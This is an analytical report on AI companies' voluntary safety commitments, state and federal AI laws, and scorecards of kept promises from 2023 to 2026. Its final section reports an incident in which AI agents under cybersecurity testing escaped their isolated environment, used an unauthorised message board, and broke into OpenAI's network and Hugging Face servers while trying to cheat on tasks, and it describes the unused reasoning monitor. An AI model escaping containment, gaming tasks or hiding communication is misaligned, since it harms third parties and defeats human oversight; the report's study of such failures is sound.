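Nobody outside the companies knows how typical the published documents are. Haugen wanted to expose failures, and Kentucky's lawyers wanted to win a case, so neither had reason to include a study of a safeguard that worked well. The documents are good evidence of what some employees knew at the time, but not of what share of a company's safeguards failed. A regulator with legal access could estimate that share by requesting a list of all the company's internal studies and reading a random sample.

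Trial records are less one-sided than leaks because both parties can introduce documents and question witnesses. Meta's lawyers, for example, submitted the presentation containing the 18.3% figure. But lawyers on both sides choose what to submit, and a settlement can end a case before one side has presented its evidence, as happened in Oakland.

Internal estimates are also less authoritative than they seem when a newspaper prints them. In the 2019 post, one employee cited the 2% from earlier work, and outsiders could not examine the method behind it. A leaked estimate may also be out of date. Facebook's proactive rate quadrupled in a few years, so a 2019 estimate may not describe its performance in 2021.

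Leaks are an especially misleading way to compare companies, because a company that studies how its product affects teenagers produces documents that can later embarrass it, and a company that does no such research has none to leak. Meta's files contain a lot about adults approaching children, yet the New Mexico court heard that sextortion was mainly a problem on Snapchat. If lawmakers punish only the companies with damaging research, others will learn to do less research. Requiring every large platform to do the same studies would avoid this.

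Adversarial tests can cover tools that a company never studied, and anyone with an account can repeat them. One clear failure disproves a claim that a filter blocks certain phrases. But testers look for ways around a safeguard, and a few test accounts can't show how many teenagers find the same ways or are harmed by them. Companies also keep changing their products, so a tool that failed in July 2025 may work now, and one that passed may have been removed.

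Testing whether Teen Accounts reduce harm would require giving the protections to a random group of teenagers before the rest, then asking both groups about unwanted contact and upsetting content. Only Meta can run that experiment or let others do so. Under the proposed settlement, an independent auditor would assess whether Meta has introduced the safety features and how effective they are.

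## How voluntary commitments were used in AI lawmaking, 2023–2026

Social media companies could answer lawmakers with years of figures on deleted posts and safety tools. AI companies had few such figures when governments began considering rules for them in 2023, so they mostly offered promises. Over the next three years, people cited those promises in arguments both for and against legislation.

### The 2023 White House commitments

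In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard unreleased models against theft, to report their models' limitations publicly and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept these commitments.

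The companies said the commitments would last until regulations covering substantially the same issues were in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. The law firm thought the commitments might show lawmakers which rules the industry would support, or "perhaps forestall regulation" by making Congress feel less urgency. In its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration presented the commitments as a step towards binding rules and promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation.

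The order came that October and required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Some of the voluntary commitments had therefore become mandatory within about three months. But like voluntary commitments, requirements that depend on a president's order are easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

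Congress passed no equivalent law, but the voluntary commitments are a weak explanation. Morrison Foerster described US legislators in 2023 as still gathering information and "not close to enacting a national AI law". No bill was close enough to passing for the commitments to have stopped it, though they may have made delay easier to defend, as with derivatives in the 1990s.

In November 2023, as negotiators were settling the final terms of the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The three governments asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and they worried about burdening European developers. They did not claim that companies already had the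 risks under control. The following month, negotiators agreed on binding duties for all providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. They kept a code, but as a way for companies to show they were obeying the law.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year.

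OpenAI opposed the bill that August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security. He also argued that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta had also written to Wiener to warn that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development. These were mainly arguments about jurisdiction and innovation. Citing existing safety work would have weakened these arguments, because a company that already does what a bill requires has little reason to leave the state over it.

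Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. This was the most prominent use of voluntary commitments in the dispute, and he used them to argue for the bill.

Anthropic discussed existing safety work in more detail than OpenAI's reply had required, and it too concluded that a law would help. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had adopted safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. He added that other companies had no framework or only a vague one, and that nothing prevented any company from misleading the public about its tests. Amodei thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Anthropic had earlier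 asked for a milder bill, and legislators had made several of the changes it wanted, such as dropping a proposed state agency.

Eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill. They said it relied on testing standards that did not yet exist, a version of the argument that it is too early to regulate.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

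None of these reasons was that companies were already handling the problem. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected part of OpenAI's case, saying that California might be right to act alone if Congress did not. A veto message may leave out a governor's political reasons, and the industry lobbied hard against the bill. Still, there is little public evidence that SB 1047 was vetoed because of voluntary safeguards. Wiener nevertheless treated voluntary commitments as the alternative to the bill when he responded to the veto, saying that they are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

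### Turning company practice into legal duties

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach and cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies that had kept damaging research from the public. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify how safe their models must be. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers were already doing.

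In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI suggested that California treat a company as complying with state rules if the company had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing a voluntary document would then have replaced a legal duty. The final law did not treat signing the EU code as compliance.

New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main terms.

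| Measure | What it adds to voluntary practice | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A duty to publish and follow a safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million per violation | How much risk to accept, which safeguards to use, whether to hire outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Much the same choices as in California |
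| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Most of the framework's content |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published July 2025 | Reports on each of the most powerful models to the EU's AI Office, outside evaluation in many cases, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Whether to sign, and how much risk to accept, subject to the AI Office's assessment |

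These measures help most by covering more developers. SB 53 applies to every developer above its thresholds for computing power and revenue, including those that never wrote a framework voluntarily. It also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which addresses one of the gaps Amodei had pointed out to Newsom.

The laws do less to keep protections strong. Under California's SB 53, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, which would at least make the weakening visible. But a company that faces fines for breaking its own rules has a reason to write undemanding ones, as websites did when the FTC began punishing false privacy policies. SB 53 reduces this problem by listing subjects that a framework must cover, but it sets no minimum standard for most of them.

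Audit requirements proved harder to pass than disclosure requirements. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Illinois became the first state to adopt one. The value of the Illinois requirement will depend on what auditors check. If they only confirm that a company followed its own framework, the audits could have little effect, as happened with Responsible Care, whose members' certified management systems had no detectable effect on emissions.

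New York's law became milder between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. She said she wanted to create a common benchmark among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. The companies' existing safeguards still influenced the result indirectly, because California's law was largely based on them.

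The EU code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the Act, so a missing signature matters much less than it did for the EU's original hate-speech code.

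The Trump administration wanted Congress to override state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order that December to curb state regulation, and in 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Supporters of these proposals usually argued that conflicting state rules would slow innovation, not that companies already had safety under control. The argument that companies had safety under control became much more prominent in September 2026.

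### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, most famously those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump signed the accord along with six company representatives: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

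Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his administration's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both accounts describe the same meeting, six companies and four points, so these are almost certainly two names for one agreement.

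Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
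- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. If they keep their promises, the structure will be more complete than the 2023 commitments, which provided for outside testing but no independent board committee.

The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw among the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the published accord specified none. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

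Some signatories of the 2026 accord claimed less for it. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies did not see it as the only thing they would ever do. Amodei also called it a start and said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In 2023 the companies had described their commitments as lasting until regulation arrived, but the 2026 text treats regulation as only a possibility and sets no date for reviewing whether it is needed.

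Trump and Johnson also gave other reasons for not legislating. Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, and that law enforcement would catch people who misused them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the accord, which depends on outside auditors being able to assess the companies' controls. Johnson said that changes in technology had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete, and that agreement in Congress was hard to reach.

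Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remained at an impasse. The accord can't be the reason there was no federal law that autumn, because Congress was already deadlocked and Trump already opposed new AI rules. It may matter more if a bill later comes to a vote and opponents can point to auditors and board committees already at work.

Zuckerberg reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). That gave one of the firms to be overseen a large part in deciding what the oversight would cover. It doesn't make the terms bad, and companies know better than officials which controls they can build quickly.

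Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments. Survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that an agreement has less political value when companies are missing, since support for regulation fell most when every company took part. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans were already worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll can't show whether the accord changed public opinion.

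### The first deadlines

In early October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the administration did not set it up to write strict rules.

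The accord included no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced some dates (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
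| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, which is only an aim |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can now check whether a company has missed one. The timetable also shows how quickly companies can act voluntarily. If they keep to it, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audits.

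But the steps mostly test whether safeguards exist. The auditors have no deadline and don't have to publish their findings. The derivatives dealers who met with the New York Fed in 2005 promised specific cuts in their backlog of old trades, but the AI companies have promised no comparable reduction in, for example, how often their models gain access to systems without permission.

The schedule could also cause trouble, because each company is due to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. The outside auditors who reviewed Wall Street's risk models in the 1990s gave no opinion on them because no accepted standard existed. An AI auditor may face the same problem, or may have to judge a company against standards the company wrote in January.

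The FTC could enforce some of the promises without a new law, as it did with websites' privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The agency might bring a case against a company that falsely advertised an independent audit, but a company that openly admitted it had not hired an auditor would have broken the accord and probably no federal law.

### How supporters and critics judged the accord

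In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepted that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report from San Francisco's Tech Week, found many founders and investors delighted with the White House's stance. It also judged that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

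That judgement fits the federal government better than the states. The federal government had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, but by then California's law was in force and two more were about to follow. Supporters can reasonably answer that a national agreement covers companies' operations everywhere and can be revised as soon as the technology changes. Its speed also counts in its favour, since Congress had produced nothing comparable in three years.

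Critics doubted that companies would restrain themselves when doing so was expensive. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution shortly before the accord, stressed the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. He was concerned that the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) took its title from a harsher criticism of the accord.

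Evidence from other industries supports part of this criticism. Responsible Care did better on accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than on pollution, which mostly hurt their neighbours. AI incidents fall in between. A model that breaks into another firm's systems embarrasses its developer and may lead to a lawsuit, so companies have some reason of their own to prevent it. They have less reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed anything they could pay in damages.

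### Companies that asked for binding law

AI companies have also asked for regulation, though their support has sometimes been brief. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. A lawmaker who treated the first statement as a lasting commitment would have been mistaken, as would one who relied on the voluntary safeguards that companies later dropped. Musk also backed SB 1047, somewhat reluctantly, even though it would probably have covered his own AI company.

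Anthropic's support for legislation has been more consistent. It had a commercial reason to favour laws such as SB 53, because it already had a safety framework and would gain if rivals without one had to catch up. Its evidence still has some value despite that motive, as in Denicolò's model of a firm that wants stricter rules. Its own practice shows that a well-funded developer can afford to publish a framework, but is weaker evidence of whether the framework is strict enough.

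In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the organisations evaluating models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

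The draft would have gone further than the September accord and SB 53 in one respect, since neither gives the government power to block anything. But the draft's standard of proof is demanding. Officials might have to rely on evidence held mainly by the developer to show that a catastrophe was imminent, when nobody fully understood the model's abilities.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. If the federal law replaced Illinois's annual audits with evaluations by unlicensed organisations, companies could face weaker outside checks than they would without it. If it overrode only state rules that it matched or exceeded, it would extend binding duties to the whole country without weakening those checks.

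## Scoring AI companies against their public commitments

All six companies that signed the September 2026 accord had already made public promises about AI safety, at the White House in 2023 or at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers and advocacy groups have since checked whether companies kept these promises and another about elections, mostly using scorecards.

### How a promise becomes a score

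The most detailed scorecard is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It covers the seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments themselves. They searched what each company had published about its own conduct up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the documents did not show this or if the researchers found none.

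One indicator comes from the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who obtained them could run a copy of the model. Companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services.

The full version of the study gives a reason for every score. Wang and colleagues credited Anthropic because its safety framework referred to an insider risk programme, but found no evidence of one at OpenAI. Meta got zero because it had said it intended to set up a programme but had not shown that it had. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell related security services, but they also got zero because none had clearly said that it protected its own models this way. A company that sells such services may well use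 them itself, so IBM's zero means only that it had not shown that it did.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6%. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score. Because the scores involved a good deal of judgement, the ranking of companies that are one or two indicators apart means little.

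### Results for the White House commitments

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the search ended. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper. The abstract gives 54% and the journal's web page gives 52%, but 53.3% matches the individual scores, which add up to 256 points out of 480.

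Companies earned 36 of those points automatically because the promise did not apply to them. For example, eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because their main models produced neither. Without the automatic points, the average is just under 50%.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Elsewhere, the paper gives the average for this commitment as 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir. The researchers treated it as exempt and gave it full marks in the detailed scores, but counted it among the 11 zeros in the summary.

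The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. Its members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Each member earned two points, on two indicators, for membership itself, but excluding those indicators only narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better from the start. The study did not score companies that never signed, so it lacks the kind of comparison that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care.

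Some companies judged themselves more generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it published material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that under information sharing, which they took to mean sharing more than was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but had not said whether the bounty covered its AI systems.

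Even a real bug bounty can be too narrow to help much. A year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues read the scheme as covering them and gave OpenAI the point. OpenAI may have changed its rules in between, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have interpreted the same rules differently.

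The scoring was sometimes lenient too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Companies got credit for such steps even when their other conduct conflicted with them. A New Mexico jury later found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms for young users. The score and the verdict can both be right, because the indicator measured only whether Meta had taken a constructive step.

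### What companies said about the Munich election accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies promised to counter deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories and includes a pledge of transparency. A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how the companies had followed through on the accord's eight commitments. It was published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours binding rules on the subject.

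The companies had three chances to report. US Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information, and 12 replied. Across the three chances, companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

That figure shows only how much companies were willing to discuss, which is a low bar. The Brennan Center assumed that everything they wrote was true and checked none of it independently. Its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies separately on each of the three occasions. A company that sent no report on one occasion received "not met" ratings for it, even if it had reported on another, and these made up 65.5% of all "not met" ratings. The rest went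 to companies whose reports left out a commitment. Anthropic's letter to Warner, for instance, covered seven of the eight commitments and omitted public education.

The Brennan Center asked companies to go through the numbered commitments one by one, and it also published the replies it received. Amazon (2025) replied 12 days after the deadline with a general statement about its AI safety work, including watermarks in generated images, but did not mention elections. Arm, which designs computer processors, sent a paragraph about technology for tracing where digital content comes from. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied the same day and pointed to its latest update on elections.

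Google referred the Brennan Center to its existing update on the accord but answered separately about the White House commitments. It listed its signature on the Seoul commitments under the promise to share information about risks, and the Munich accord under the promise to label AI-generated content. Both entries cited a new promise as progress on an old one, though Google also listed practical work. Google's answer on model weights described a general security framework and an industry coalition but no programme for detecting insider threats, so it did not fill the gap that Wang and colleagues had found in the company's public documents.

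The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. The accord set no common measures, and nobody knows how much deceptive content would have circulated without it, so a signatory could cite this as success but could not show that the accord was responsible.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Among other things, they promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise was unusually easy to check because it included a specific document and a deadline.

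| When the framework appeared | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| Early February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Early February 2025, as a draft | xAI |

At least ten of the 16 had therefore published something by the time of the summit, six of them within days of it. A fixed date seems to have prompted action, as it did with the derivatives dealers' backlog of trades. The three companies that already had a framework when they signed had promised little new on this point.

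The remaining signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said Z.ai still had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. The experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

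The index's reviewers judged practices against their own idea of what adequate safety requires, so a company that promised very little could fail even if it kept every promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

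Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own agenda. Companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 superintelligence statement that it organised. The grades are best read as the opinion of informed critics. Even so, four companies with White House scores between 67% and 83% got no better than a C+ from the institute.

| Scorecard | What a good result means | Main result |
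|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | The company's documents show that it took a promised step | 53.3% average |
| Munich accord | The company said something about a commitment | 66.4% average among responses |
| Seoul framework promise | The company published a framework on time | At least ten of 16, including one draft |
| AI Safety Index | Experts consider the company's practices adequate | Best grade C+ |

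These results use different scales and cover different companies, but companies did better when they only had to produce a document or statement than when reviewers judged its quality. The Future of Life Institute found that published frameworks sometimes lacked measurable danger thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also noted that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, so the recent versions are not due to voluntary promises alone.

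An overall grade can also hide a change in an important promise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, graded seven of the same companies. By 2026, six of their scores had risen slightly and xAI's had fallen, though the small rises mean little because the indicators and conditions changed between editions. Four of the six companies with higher scores had by then weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated as the main news. A lawmaker who looked only at the grades would have missed the weaker pledges.

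### Which promises companies kept

The individual scores in the White House study show which kinds of promise companies kept most often.

| Promise | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| List inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Publish the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publish the results of attempts to make the model misbehave | 5 |
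| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped sell their products. Describing a model's abilities is advertising, and a list of prohibited uses offers some legal protection. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release, a much more demanding commitment.

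Cost only partly explains the scores. The eight companies whose models made images or sound averaged about 84% on labelling, even though it takes real engineering work. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the group that writes the main technical standard for labelling, so they had already invested in the idea. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which is cheap, but the scoring here was strict. A $2 million education fund from Microsoft and OpenAI didn't count because its description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its limits or its effects on society.

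Model weight security is another exception to the idea that self-interest drives compliance. Companies have an interest in protecting their weights, because a competitor with stolen weights could offer the same product without paying to develop it. Yet this commitment had the lowest average score. Companies may have neglected security, or they may have taken measures they did not disclose.

### Whether silence should count as failure

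The main objection to these scores is that they measure disclosure. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with none, and a company that writes at length can score well without being any safer. Ratings can also depend on how specific a disclosure is. The Brennan Center rated Google's promise on public education partly met based on its website update, which mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, but met based on its letter to Warner, which gave specifics such as a €25 million investment.

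Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, and that publishing too much detail about security could help thieves. So for 23 of the 30 indicators, a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment.

The other seven indicators come from the commitment on public reporting, which a company breaches by saying nothing. Companies scored 86% on the four that cover a model's abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but only 35% on the three that cover safety evaluations, risks to society and attempts to make the model misbehave. The 35% score is the study's strongest evidence of broken promises, though some of the failures were partial. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, published safety results that left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

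Secrecy is also a weak excuse for some of the other zeros. At least one developer met each of the three security indicators, so companies can evidently confirm that a safeguard exists without explaining how to defeat it. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept every commitment.

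An undisclosed safeguard may protect the public well, but it can't support the "already handling it" argument. A company that asks lawmakers to drop a bill because its models are already secure is asking them to rely on evidence they haven't seen. If publishing that evidence would be dangerous, the company can show it in confidence to a regulator or an independent auditor. The reviewer can then tell lawmakers whether the claim is true.

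## What happened after AI companies' safety claims

A company can get credit for publishing a safeguard and keep that credit after the safeguard fails. Incident reports, leaked emails and rewritten policies are better evidence of which promises companies kept.

### OpenAI's promise to test its models

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Less than a year later, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

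An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. But another representative, whom the Post did not name, acknowledged that the company had compressed the safety review into one week, according to The Verge. The representative said the company was rethinking its whole approach.

OpenAI ran the tests, so it kept its promise in a narrow sense, but it had not promised to let testing take as long as necessary. Nobody has shown that a longer review would have found a danger that the tests missed. Still, a company that sets the launch date first has a reason to decide that a week of testing is enough.

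### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure occurred while it was keeping the same promise to look for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it was running cybersecurity tests on several agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The company had tested that environment, but the agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, largely because they were trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

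In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that it already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and on a significant majority of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

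OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives customers. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The safeguards apparently worked well where OpenAI used them, so the problem was that it didn't use them everywhere. In June 2026 the company could have truthfully told lawmakers that it monitored most of its internal coding agents, and lawmakers would have learned nothing from this about the unmonitored tests.

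OpenAI also had several chances to act sooner.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
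| 5 July | The agents' activity had caused an outage | The security team fixed known weaknesses, and the tests later resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It called the incident a "warning shot" and said customer data was not affected.

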